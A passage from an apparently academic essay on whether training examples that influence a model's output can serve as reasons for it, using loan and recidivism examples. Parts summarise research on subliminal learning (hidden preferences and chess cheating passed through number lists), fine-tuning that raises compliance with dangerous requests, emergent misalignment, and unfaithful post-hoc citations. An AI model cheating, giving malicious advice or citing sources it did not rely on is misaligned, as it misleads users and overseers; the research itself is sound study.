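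Citations raise the same problem. Systems that add fetched documents to the prompt often cite them in the answer, but the model may not have used the documents it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes the answer, and then attaches a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the answer did not depend on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Rewarding models for correct answers during training did not reduce the rate.

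An unfaithful citation, meaning one to a document the system did not rely on, can still help someone check whether a claim is true, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the output was based on. For example, if a lender's system cites a report on default rates when refusing an applicant it would have refused anyway, refuting the report would not change the result.

### How much of the gap comes from the methods

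The first large test of tracing facts to training examples already pointed to faults in the methods. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a model on sentences that state real facts, then checked which methods could find the right sentences. BM25 reached an MRR of 0.78, against 0.68 for the best combination of methods that use the model. When they replaced the real facts with invented ones and varied the wording, the gradient method TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. (To save computation, they ranked only a small set of candidates for each fact, so the scores for TracIn are upper limits.)

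Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the model had partly learned many of the real facts before fine-tuning. It would then have learned little from the sentences stating those facts, leaving little for a gradient method to detect. When the facts are invented, the model can only have learned them from the sentences that state them, so the examples that influence an output are also the ones that support it.

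Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, followed up this idea with invented facts that they gradually made harder to trace. For example, they taught a model with four billion parameters that a made-up function always returns a certain value. TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when there was one document per fact. It found fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when there were 50 differently worded ones per fact. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced its success rate to almost zero.

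They traced much of the failure to the standard loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They compared it with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The gradients of the two are

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

so the first is (1 − *p*) times the second. If the finished model predicts a token with 99 per cent confidence, the standard loss shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of what the log-odds would give. The tokens that state a well-learned fact are often exactly the ones the model now predicts with confidence. Their signal almost vanishes, and averaging over the rest of the document buries what remains.

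Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and scored each document by its top few tokens. In one setting, these changes let a simple gradient comparison find 100 per cent of the correct documents, up from 1 per cent. Across several methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

A method that finds more supporting documents may not measure influence better, because a developer could tune it to favour text that looks relevant. Yu and colleagues have some evidence against this worry, since on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts, log-odds also improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. The old scores had missed documents that both stated the facts and helped the model learn them.

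A document may also rank high just because it influenced the phrasing, since most methods score documents by their effect on an exact string of words. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead measures a document's effect on a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. For a loan decision, it would be useful to measure the effect on the risk rating, not on the wording of the letter.

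### How much comes from the way models learn

If models learn facts from documents that do not state them, even better attribution scores cannot make the examples that influence an output match those that support it. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for facts that a model had demonstrably learned from particular sentences. For each fact, they removed every sentence that named both its entities (such as Warsaw and Poland), along with sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. They trained small models with and without these sentences on two collections, one of 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and the other of 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

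The removals lowered accuracy less than one might expect. On facts with enough coverage, it fell from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent on the first collection and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts on the first collection and 261 on Wikipedia were known to the full model but not to the model trained after the removals, fewer than half of those the full models knew. Some answers improved. Removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it answered "Prague" instead. The sentences about Poland had influenced an answer about another country by making a wrong answer more likely.

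For the facts that did pass, Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten sentences that each of three attribution methods ranked highest. At most 35 per cent of these sentences named both entities in the first collection, and at most 26 per cent did in Wikipedia. Of one method's top sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent contained only one of the two entities and 19 per cent contained both.

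These figures are a fair measure of support and, if anything, overstate it, since a sentence can name Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital of France. But they overstate error, because they count as misses some sentences that name a single entity but were among those removed, and so may well have helped to teach the fact. Other misses do look like errors, such as the high ranking of fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which magnifies a single name in a very short text. They also used one random seed and models much smaller than those in commercial use.

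Retraining experiments that don't use attribution scores avoid this ambiguity. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) returned open models with one and seven billion parameters to the stretch of training just before they learned certain facts. They replaced every document in that stretch that names both entities in a fact, then repeated the training. The models learned less, but their accuracy on those facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. Replacing every document that names either entity stopped the learning completely, but required changing 17 to 44 per cent of the data.

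Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that earlier parts of the training data could have stated the same facts, so this does not prove that the models inferred them from partial mentions. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar pattern in Persian. A model still got many facts right after sentences naming both entities were removed, and removing all mentions of the subject lowered its accuracy more.

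Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted how often each fact appeared in the Wikipedia text they used to train eight small models. Their fitted curve gives a 12 per cent chance of a correct answer for a fact with no matching sentence. They suggest that the models guess from related facts, or that the simple matching method missed some statements. Direct statements still matter a great deal, since accuracy was about 80 to 90 per cent for facts with at least 1,024 matches and about a third or less for the rest.

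So the gap has both causes. Yu and colleagues' correction shows that common methods overlook supporting documents that influenced the model, and better methods should find more of them. The retraining experiments suggest that some influence comes from documents that merely mention the right names, so a perfect method would report those documents too.

### Answers that no document states

In tests on factual questions, researchers can look for training documents that state the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They used influence functions to rank five million training documents by their influence on each answer from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

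For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, even though the sample contained some of the answers and intermediate steps. The influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed.

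Ruis and colleagues could not score the whole training set, so their sample may have missed rarer documents that contain the exact answers. They think this is unlikely for such easy arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports their view.

A student asked to defend the answer that a line's slope is 3 would cite the formula and the two points used to calculate the slope. A page that gives the formula fails the corroborative test because it does not entail that answer. The page supports the method, and the answer is right only if the model applied the method correctly to the right numbers.

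A loan decision resembles the slope questions more than the factual ones. No training document states that this applicant will default, so a search for text that entails the rating should find nothing. At best, the lender would find sound general guidance on judging credit. To use that as a reason for the refusal, the lender would still have to show that the guidance fits this applicant's income and debts, and that the model used the right figures.

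## Influential examples that could not count as reasons

A page that explains how to calculate a slope at least supports the method behind a model's answer. Other training examples influence an output without supporting it in any way.

A competent judge, someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the result, can help identify these examples. The judge sees the example and the output, but not the attribution score, and decides whether the example counts for the output, against it, or neither. In the lender's table of five records, a judge would count each default in favor of the refusal and each repayment against it. A bread recipe would count neither way, however high its score.

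### A preference learned from numbers

In **subliminal learning** (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), one model picks up another's preference from data that never mention it. Feng, Springer and colleagues reproduced the effect with an open seven-billion-parameter model in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They instructed one copy of the model, the teacher, to love cats, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers in the requested format. Then they trained a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and asked it in 50 ways to name its favourite animal.

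The result depended heavily on the training settings. After training on 25,800 lists, a student whose parameters were all trainable named the cat 3 per cent of the time. Other students used low-rank adaptation, a common memory-saving method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully trainable student also developed a strong preference for the cat.

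A judge who read "654, 823, 571" would find nothing in it for or against cats. Both students were also trained on the same lists, under different settings, so whatever support the lists gave to an answer was the same for both, and only the lists' influence changed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, in roughly one direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they left the direction in place, training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the effect. The direction slightly changes which numbers the model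 writes and also changes which animal it names. The student learns the direction because it helps to predict the numbers, and so acquires the preference for cats as well.

This would explain why the teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers would not push it towards cats. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026). Feng and colleagues did get weak transfer between different models.

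The effect is also fragile in other ways. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed to transfer a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans". But the effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues adjusted a teacher's activations so that it cheated at chess, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the original model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences can also pass between models that take images.

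If a lender trained its model on routine text written by an older copy of the model that was biased against some trade, the bias might carry over to the new one. Even a perfect attribution method would then list documents that never mention the trade.

### Backgrounds and bullet points

A model can also learn from the wrong part of an example. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the standard case, an image model that relies on the background instead of the object. If nearly all the ducks in its training photographs are on water, the model may label a hen beside a lake as a duck, and the duck photographs will be influential. Someone comparing the pictures would count them as evidence against that label, because the hen looks unlike any of the ducks.

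In text, format can play the role of background. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmless-looking examples made a model much more willing to comply with dangerous requests. A disproportionate number of these examples were lists, bullet points and maths questions, though a bulleted list is not a reason to help with something dangerous.

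Reddy and colleagues started with a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples and removed the fifth whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder resisted attacks better than models trained on data that a language model had filtered by reading it. Gradient similarity was therefore a better guide to the examples' effects than a judgment of their content.

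An example can also pass the judge's test when the model has learned only a shortcut from it. A judge would accept the lending manual's rule about missed payments as a reason for refusing a loan, even if the model had learned only the manual's layout.

### Narrow training, broad effects

**Emergent misalignment** is a broad change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. In the first demonstration, by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on topics unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code requested for teaching purposes.

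Reddy and colleagues looked for the connection in the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They picked one program of each kind at random and checked which had a gradient more like those of the model's harmful answers. The insecure program did 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50. A judge would not think that a program with careless file permissions had any bearing on whether AI should rule over people.

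Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used retraining to test whether the worst examples were also the most influential. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then repeated the training without a fifth of the examples, chosen either by influence score or by how harmful the safety classifier WildGuard rated their content.

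| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth rated least harmful | about 47% |

All the advice was bad, so WildGuard could only distinguish degrees of badness, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a better harmfulness rating may exist. They also found that the most influential examples differed from model to model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that influence depends on content, since a piece of bad advice is equally bad whichever model trains on it.

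A list of influential examples is hard to interpret when they have little visible connection with the output. *Concept Influence*, by Kowal and colleagues, describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

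When the researchers instead scored examples by their effect on the trait "evil", the output in the influence function was

$$f_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x),$$

where *a*(*x*) is the model's activations on the text *x*, and *v* is the direction that represents the trait. The leading groups now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Kowal and colleagues also retrained models after removing the top-scoring examples, and on all four of their datasets this version reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did.

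The second list is clearly more useful to a developer who wants to clean a dataset, but it is no closer to a justification. A judge would not count either a conspiracy theory or a recipe as a reason to attack someone. If anything, the second list is easier to misuse, because documents on the right topic can be mistaken for grounds for a violent answer, while a document about tax relief would not be.

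### When a stranger's record decides the case

In all these cases many examples acted together, but Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, found that a single irrelevant record can change a prediction. They trained a small neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicted with 0.87 confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than that. They then removed one record that a judge would not count for or against this prediction, that of a 39-year-old male service worker who had left school after 11th grade. The retrained network predicted that the woman did not earn that much.

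They define a person's **leave-one-out unfairness** as the highest chance that removing any one record would change the prediction for that person:

$$\mathrm{LUF}(x)=\max_i\;\Pr\!\left[h_D(x)\neq h_{D\setminus i}(x)\right].$$

Here *h* is the model trained on the data in the subscript, and the probability comes from the randomness of training. Black and Fredrikson fixed that randomness in most of their experiments, so removing an example either changed a prediction or did not.

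For most datasets they tried 100 removals, one at a time. At least one removal changed the prediction for about 7 per cent of people in a German credit dataset, 10 per cent in the census data, and 77 per cent of cases in a face-matching task. These shares are minimums, because other removals might have changed more predictions. On most datasets, many of the affected predictions had confidence above 0.9.

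Linear models, which draw a straight boundary between the two outcomes, were much steadier except at matching faces, a task they did badly. The few predictions that changed were nearly all close calls. The lender's table shows why simple models behave this way. Removing a record with value *xᵢ* from a band of *n* borrowers changes the estimate *p* by

$$\frac{p-x_i}{n-1}.$$

With 100 records and an estimate of 0.6, removing one record changes the estimate by at most about 0.006, so it can only affect applicants who are almost exactly at the threshold. In a neural network, removing a record can bend the decision boundary far from that record.

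Changing the random seed had effects of a similar size, and a larger one on the German credit data. This is **predictive multiplicity**, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as equally accurate models giving meaningfully different predictions for the same person. Randomness in training makes attribution scores harder to check, and here it also determines what happens to someone. A seed has no content that could be shown to the judge as a reason.

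### Is the dependence itself an objection?

Black and Fredrikson think a fair decision should not depend on whether some other person happened to be in the training data. If it does, they think this casts doubt on whatever reasons the institution gives for the decision.

That seems too broad to me. In the table of five, the refusal also depends on each default, and the applicant complains that five records are too few. Nobody would object to the use of past borrowers' records. The complaint about the census network is different because the record that decided the woman's case is irrelevant to it.

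A lender might defend its decisions in close cases by comparing them to the hospital's lottery, provided it tells applicants that chance played a part. That defence fails for the woman in the census data, because the network's confidence of 0.87 implied that her case was fairly clear. Learning that a model trained on practically the same data gave the opposite answer removes the grounds for that confidence. It is therefore a defeater for the prediction, though it does not show that the opposite prediction is right.

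How often this matters depends on the system. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that disagreement between models that predict reoffending may affect only a small proportion of cases, on average those near the threshold. It proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This would increase the number of missed people who go on to reoffend, but it would still miss far fewer than the system in use. The paper argues that for punitive decisions the institution should bear the burden of the uncertainty. That argument applies poorly to loans, because a refusal is not a punishment and a borrower who defaults is also worse off.

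Freiesleben and colleagues ask only that institutions tell people how much predictive multiplicity affects the decision made about them. One measure is the chance that two training runs agree. If 60 per cent of runs would refuse an applicant, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance that two coin tosses match. I would want to know that before accepting a refusal. It matters more if many lenders buy the same model, because the applicant then cannot escape the effect of an unlucky random seed by applying elsewhere.

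### What a judge can miss

One limit of the judge's test is that a reader may overlook something that is there. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers, and a language model that knows the hidden preference removes answers that hint at it. According to Feng and colleagues, subtle traces survive this filter, and people who read the data can often identify them. A verdict of "neither" may therefore mean that the judge missed a trace.

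Other patterns exist only across a whole dataset. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that number lists can give away the teacher's instruction. Take the untrained model, give it some instruction *s*, and measure how badly it predicts the teacher's numbers. If *s*\* is the instruction that the teacher really had, the expected loss is

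$$\mathcal L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big].$$

The second term measures how much the model's predictions under *s* differ from those under *s*\*, averaged over the number prompts *x*. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two instructions are the same, so the true instruction gives the lowest loss. Hu and colleagues' method searches for instructions that predict the numbers well, and in 18 of 20 runs it found one that named the right animal. In another 20 runs, a language model was given examples of the data and proposed its own instructions, which never named the right animal.

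So the lists do contain information that nobody can detect by reading them, namely that someone had told the teacher to love cats. A judge who knew this would still not count the lists as a reason to prefer cats.

Letter counting is a harder case. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which it did correctly 95.2 per cent of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered out anything to do with counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on these answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In a similar run, training on the original model's answers to the same instructions brought no improvement.

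A judge would not count any of those answers for or against the claim that a phrase contains six *e*'s. Yet they made the student more reliable, and a reliabilist would say its counts are better justified as a result. The test shows whether an example is a reason for an output, but not whether the example's influence was good or bad. To learn that, the researchers had to check the student's counts against the right answers.

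The judge's knowledge matters too. Suppose a credit model learns that people who moved house shortly before applying default more often. An expert who reads one past borrower's record might dismiss the move as irrelevant. If the lender then shows that the pattern holds among thousands of borrowers the model never saw, the expert should reconsider. But if the lender could appeal to patterns that nobody has demonstrated, no example would fail the test. So when a competent judge sees no relevance in an example, the lender should have to demonstrate the pattern on new cases, which a high influence score does not do.

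## Training cases treated as precedents

A judge who doesn't accept a stranger's record as a reason for refusing a loan might accept the lender's own past decisions as one. If the lender refused someone with a good income and few debts, it can cite that refusal when an applicant with a lower income and more debt complains. An applicant can use the same argument against the lender by pointing out that it lent to someone who earned less and owed more. Courts in common-law countries reason this way under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, which requires them to decide similar cases similarly.

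Some researchers in AI and law propose treating labelled training examples as precedents. This is probably the most promising way to turn training examples into reasons, because a precedent counts in favour of a decision whether or not it affected a model's parameters.

### How one case forces another

The philosopher John Horty published a formal account of such reasoning, the result model, in 2011 and extended it to graded features in 2019. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to training data. The result model describes every case by the same features, called dimensions, and ranks the values of each dimension by how strongly they favour one outcome over the other.

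In their example, a court rates the risk that a convicted person will reoffend on two dimensions, age and number of prior offences. Being younger and having more prior offences both favour a high rating. If the court has rated a 30-year-old with 5 prior offences as high risk, it must also give that rating to a 24-year-old with 10, who is younger and has more prior offences. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument.

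In symbols, write *G*(*d*) for the value of the decided case on dimension *d* and *F*(*d*) for the value of the new one. The new case is at least as strong for outcome *s* if

$$G\preceq_s F\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad G(d)\preceq_s F(d)\ \text{ for every dimension } d,$$

where ⪯*ₛ* means "favours *s* no more than". If the decided case had outcome *s*, it then **forces** that outcome in the new one. Researchers call the limits that past cases place on later decisions **precedential constraint**.

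The rule needs no weights because it never trades one dimension off against another. A 24-year-old with 4 prior offences is six years younger than the person in the decided case but has fewer offences, so that case doesn't settle the outcome. To draw a conclusion from it, the court would have to decide how many offences a six-year age difference is worth.

### Conflicts, gaps and landmarks

Past decisions can conflict. Suppose the court rated a 35-year-old with 5 prior offences as low risk and a 40-year-old with 3 as high risk. The 35-year-old is younger and has more offences, so the 40-year-old's high rating means the 35-year-old should have been rated high too. The two decisions also require opposite ratings for a 37-year-old with 4 prior offences.

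A set of cases is **consistent** if it contains no such conflict. For inconsistent sets, van Woerkom and colleagues report the percentage of cases for which no other case forces the opposite outcome. This percentage excludes both cases in a conflicting pair, so one very odd case can exclude thousands of others.

Precedents can also leave a new case undecided. In van Woerkom and colleagues' table of six cases, no precedent forces either rating for a 45-year-old with 7 prior offences. They prove that if ages and numbers of offences have no upper limit, every finite set of cases leaves some people's ratings undecided.

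A **landmark** is a case whose own outcome the remaining cases would not force. Landmarks are useful because they force, by themselves, every outcome that the whole set forces. The definition is a leave-one-out test, but it measures a case's effect on what the other cases require, not on a trained model. As with leave-one-out tests on models, duplicates cause trouble. Two identical cases force each other's outcome, so neither is a landmark, and van Woerkom and colleagues had to delete repeated rows before counting landmarks.

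### Do real data obey their own precedents?

Applying the model to a dataset requires choosing the orders. Van Woerkom and colleagues derive them from the data, using either the correlation between each feature and the outcome or the signs of the coefficients in a logistic regression, which fits all the features together. The table gives the percentage of consistent cases under each method.

| Data | Cases | Orders from correlations | Orders from regression |
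|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Customers who leave a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| An invented welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Reoffending in Florida | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The last row uses records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. The labels in this test record whether each person reoffended within two years, not the score the program gave them.

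Two of the 88 landmarks among these cases force many of the wrong labels. One is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who was charged with a misdemeanour and later reoffended. Nearly everyone else in the data looks at least as risky as she did, so her case forces the label "reoffends" on 2,296 people who did not reoffend. The other is a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend. His case forces the opposite label on 1,765 people who reoffended.

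Neither record is faulty. A woman with a clean history who commits a second offence does not set a standard that other people then follow. To check this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and prior offences, which gave a consistency of 4.2 per cent. They then replaced the labels with the output of a simple published rule, which predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose to 100 per cent, with six landmarks among 907 cases, few enough for a person rated under the rule to read in a minute.

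So the proposal suits labels that record decisions, but it fails badly on labels that record what happened to people. The lender's table of five borrowers has the second kind of label, because it records who repaid. The lender must have decided to lend to all five, or there would have been no repayment to record. All five cases are therefore precedents for granting the new applicant a loan, even though three of the five outcomes count towards refusing it.

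### Testing the program's own scores

The decisions tested can also be the model's own. In his doctoral thesis, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom (2025) tested the scores that COMPAS had given. Because a score has more than two values, each past case sets a limit on the score of a new one. The new case must score at least as high as any weaker case and no higher than any stronger one.

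He first proved that a large family of regression models can never break this rule. Such a model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and applies a function *m* that only rises or only falls. If *X* is at least as strong as *Y* on every feature, then β*ᵢYᵢ* ≤ β*ᵢXᵢ* for each feature, whatever the sign of the coefficient, and for a rising *m*

$$m\Big(\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_iY_i\Big)\;\le\; m\Big(\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_iX_i\Big).$$

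The developers of COMPAS have said that it uses regression, so its scores should have been almost perfectly consistent. But all three raw risk scores had a consistency of 0 per cent. Van Woerkom thinks the most likely cause is missing data, since the program considers factors such as drug problems that the public records do not include. Two people who look alike in the records may therefore have differed in ways that affected their scores. A refused applicant who compares their case with a successful applicant's could also miss a relevant difference.

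The proof also creates a problem for the proposal, because it holds for any coefficients, including absurd or unjust ones. Inconsistency is a sign that something needs explaining, but consistency alone is not enough to defend a decision, since a lender that refuses everybody is also perfectly consistent.

COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on the risk scores. For this recommendation, the public records include the inputs that matter. Van Woerkom found that consistency was 81 per cent when he compared people by raw scores and 100 per cent when he compared them by decile scores, which place each person in one of ten bands relative to a comparison group. This increase seems to contradict his own proof that sorting inputs into bands can never raise consistency.

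One pair of people from the data shows what went wrong.

| | Failure to appear, raw score | General reoffending, raw score (decile) | Violent reoffending, raw score | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 21 | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 | 3 |
| Person B | 19 | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 | 4 |

Person B had the lower raw score on all three scales but got the stricter supervision. The program converted raw scores to deciles using different comparison groups, so Person B's 0.11 became an 8 and the other person's 0.14 became a 7. Van Woerkom reconstructed three of these groups for the general score. Some of the reconstructed groups were more than 99.5 per cent male, so the program probably compared many men only with other men. Many earlier studies of these data overlooked the different groups and treated the deciles as a single scale.

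There may be a good argument for comparing people with others of their own sex, but Person B can now demand it without access to the program's parameters or training data.

### Arguing over a precedent

Lawyers rarely find a precedent that settles a case outright, so they cite the closest one and argue about the differences. Prakken and Ratsma's *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (2022) turns this practice into a game for explaining a model's output, in which one player defends the output and the other attacks it. The intended uses include loan applications.

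The defender opens by citing a training case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. The attacker can *distinguish* the cited case by naming dimensions on which the new case is weaker, or cite a counterexample with the opposite outcome. The defender answers a distinction by arguing that other features compensate for it. Whoever runs out of moves loses, and the explanation is a strategy that lets the defender win against every attack.

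*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, gives a short example. A model rates a 50-year-old man with 5 prior offences as high risk, and the defender cites a 45-year-old man with 4 who was also high risk. The attacker objects that the new man is older. The defender replies that his extra offence makes up for the five years. Accepting this reply in effect means accepting a new precedent, a 50-year-old man with 4 prior offences and a high rating, which, unlike the cited case, forces the result. The dialogue makes this assumption explicit, so someone can dispute it.

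In the original game, whether one feature compensates for another depends only on the new case's values. If the new case is aged 50, a reply that works against a precedent aged 45 therefore also works against one aged 20, even though the gap is thirty years instead of five. Van Woerkom's thesis fixes this by letting compensation depend on both cases.

A more serious weakness is that the defender can nearly always win. The rules let the defender reply, without giving a reason, that a difference does not matter. If a suitable past case exists, the defender can therefore justify an output even when the precedents force the opposite one. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, though it at least shows that accepting the output means accepting a conflict. In their experiments, the defender had to rely on this reply in only one of 1,500 cases.

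In more than 90 per cent of cases in the full datasets, the defender could cite a precedent that forced the outcome. When Prakken and Ratsma ran the game on real predictions about phone customers, such a precedent existed for 97 per cent of the correct predictions and 94 per cent of the incorrect ones. The gap was wider in the admissions data, at 95 and 69 per cent. In a large and inconsistent set of cases, a precedent for a decision is therefore hardly any evidence that the decision is right.

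The defender also has a wide choice. On average, between 77 and 106 precedents tied for the best citation, depending on the dataset. Van Woerkom and colleagues cut this to between two and six by counting the dimensions on which the new case is weaker and breaking ties by the number of identical values. A lender that picked from a hundred equally good cases could choose the one that looked best, and the applicant would never hear of the rest. (How people respond to such explanations is a separate matter, and Prakken and Ratsma cite a study in which they seemed less just than other kinds.)

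### Binding without influence

Prakken and Ratsma's game justifies a model's output without using the model's internals. They acknowledge that the justification may have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. A very small model can show that a training case's status as a precedent is independent of its influence on the output.

Suppose a model rates people low or high based only on their number of prior offences. Its cutoff is halfway between the highest number among the low-rated training cases and the lowest number among the high-rated ones. The low-rated cases have 1 and 3 prior offences and the high-rated cases have 6 and 8, so the cutoff is 4.5.

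A new person with 9 prior offences gets a high rating, and the case with 8 is a binding precedent for that rating. But deleting that case leaves the line at 4.5, so it has no influence on anyone's rating.

Another person, with 4 prior offences, gets a low rating. Deleting the training case with 3 offences moves the line down to 3.5 and changes this rating to high. The low rating therefore depends on that case, but as a precedent the case does not require a low rating here, because a low rating for 3 offences does not settle how to rate somebody with 4.

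A precedent can also be too recent to be a training case. A loan that the lender granted last week may bind it today, even though its model finished training last year.

An applicant who wants a precedent therefore has no use for attribution scores. They need the lender's past decisions, the features of each case and the orders. Even a perfect list of influential examples could leave out every case that binds the lender. If the lender cites a binding case, it gives a reason for the decision but doesn't show that the model's output depended on that reason.

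### What gives a label authority

Even when labels record decisions, those decisions may not be worth following. If a lender's staff spent years turning away people from one part of town, each refusal would be a precedent for the next, and a model that continued the practice would be consistent with past decisions.

Courts have ways to avoid following mistaken precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) adds them to the formal account by giving each case a date and a court. In its simplified version of the English civil courts, a higher court binds those below it and can overrule them, the Supreme Court can overrule itself, and the 170 or so County Courts bind no court. A case that a court has validly overruled loses its force, however closely its facts match those of the new case.

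Most training labels have no more authority as precedents than County Court rulings, which do not bind later courts. A loan officer or paid annotator produced them, often in minutes, and had no authority over later applicants.

The lender could supply the missing authority by having a senior panel review past decisions, overrule the bad ones and commit to following the rest. The amount of work depends on the data. Prakken and Ratsma removed 16 of 500 cases to make their admissions data consistent, but had to remove 798 of about 7,000 from their customer data. They removed the cases that caused the most conflict. A panel should not do this automatically, because when two decisions conflict, the unusual one may be the only one that somebody thought about properly.

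Overruling would also let the lender answer the applicant who points out that all five past borrowers in the band got loans. The lender could say it learned from three defaults that its earlier policy was a mistake. It would then be using the records as statistical evidence and no longer as precedents.

When past cases still conflict, a decision-maker can at least avoid adding new conflicts. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) takes this rule from earlier work by Canavotto and illustrates it with disputes over where a person who has moved abroad should pay income tax. In one past case, the person had spent only a month abroad but had a permanent job there, and the home country won because the stay was short. In another, the person had a short stay, a permanent job and a foreign bank account,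 and won because of the job. The rulings conflict over whether a job outweighs a short stay.

The next person has a short stay and a permanent job but still owns a house in the home country. A ruling for this person would imply that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together. No court has yet held that, and it conflicts with the first ruling. A ruling for the home country creates no new conflict, so the court must rule that way.

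This solution uses Horty's other model, the reason model, in which each case includes the reason for the ruling. Training examples seldom include a reason. A label of "refused" doesn't show whether the earlier applicant's debts, job or postcode decided the case, so a later applicant who differs only in postcode cannot tell whether it applies.

### Orders, interactions and gaps

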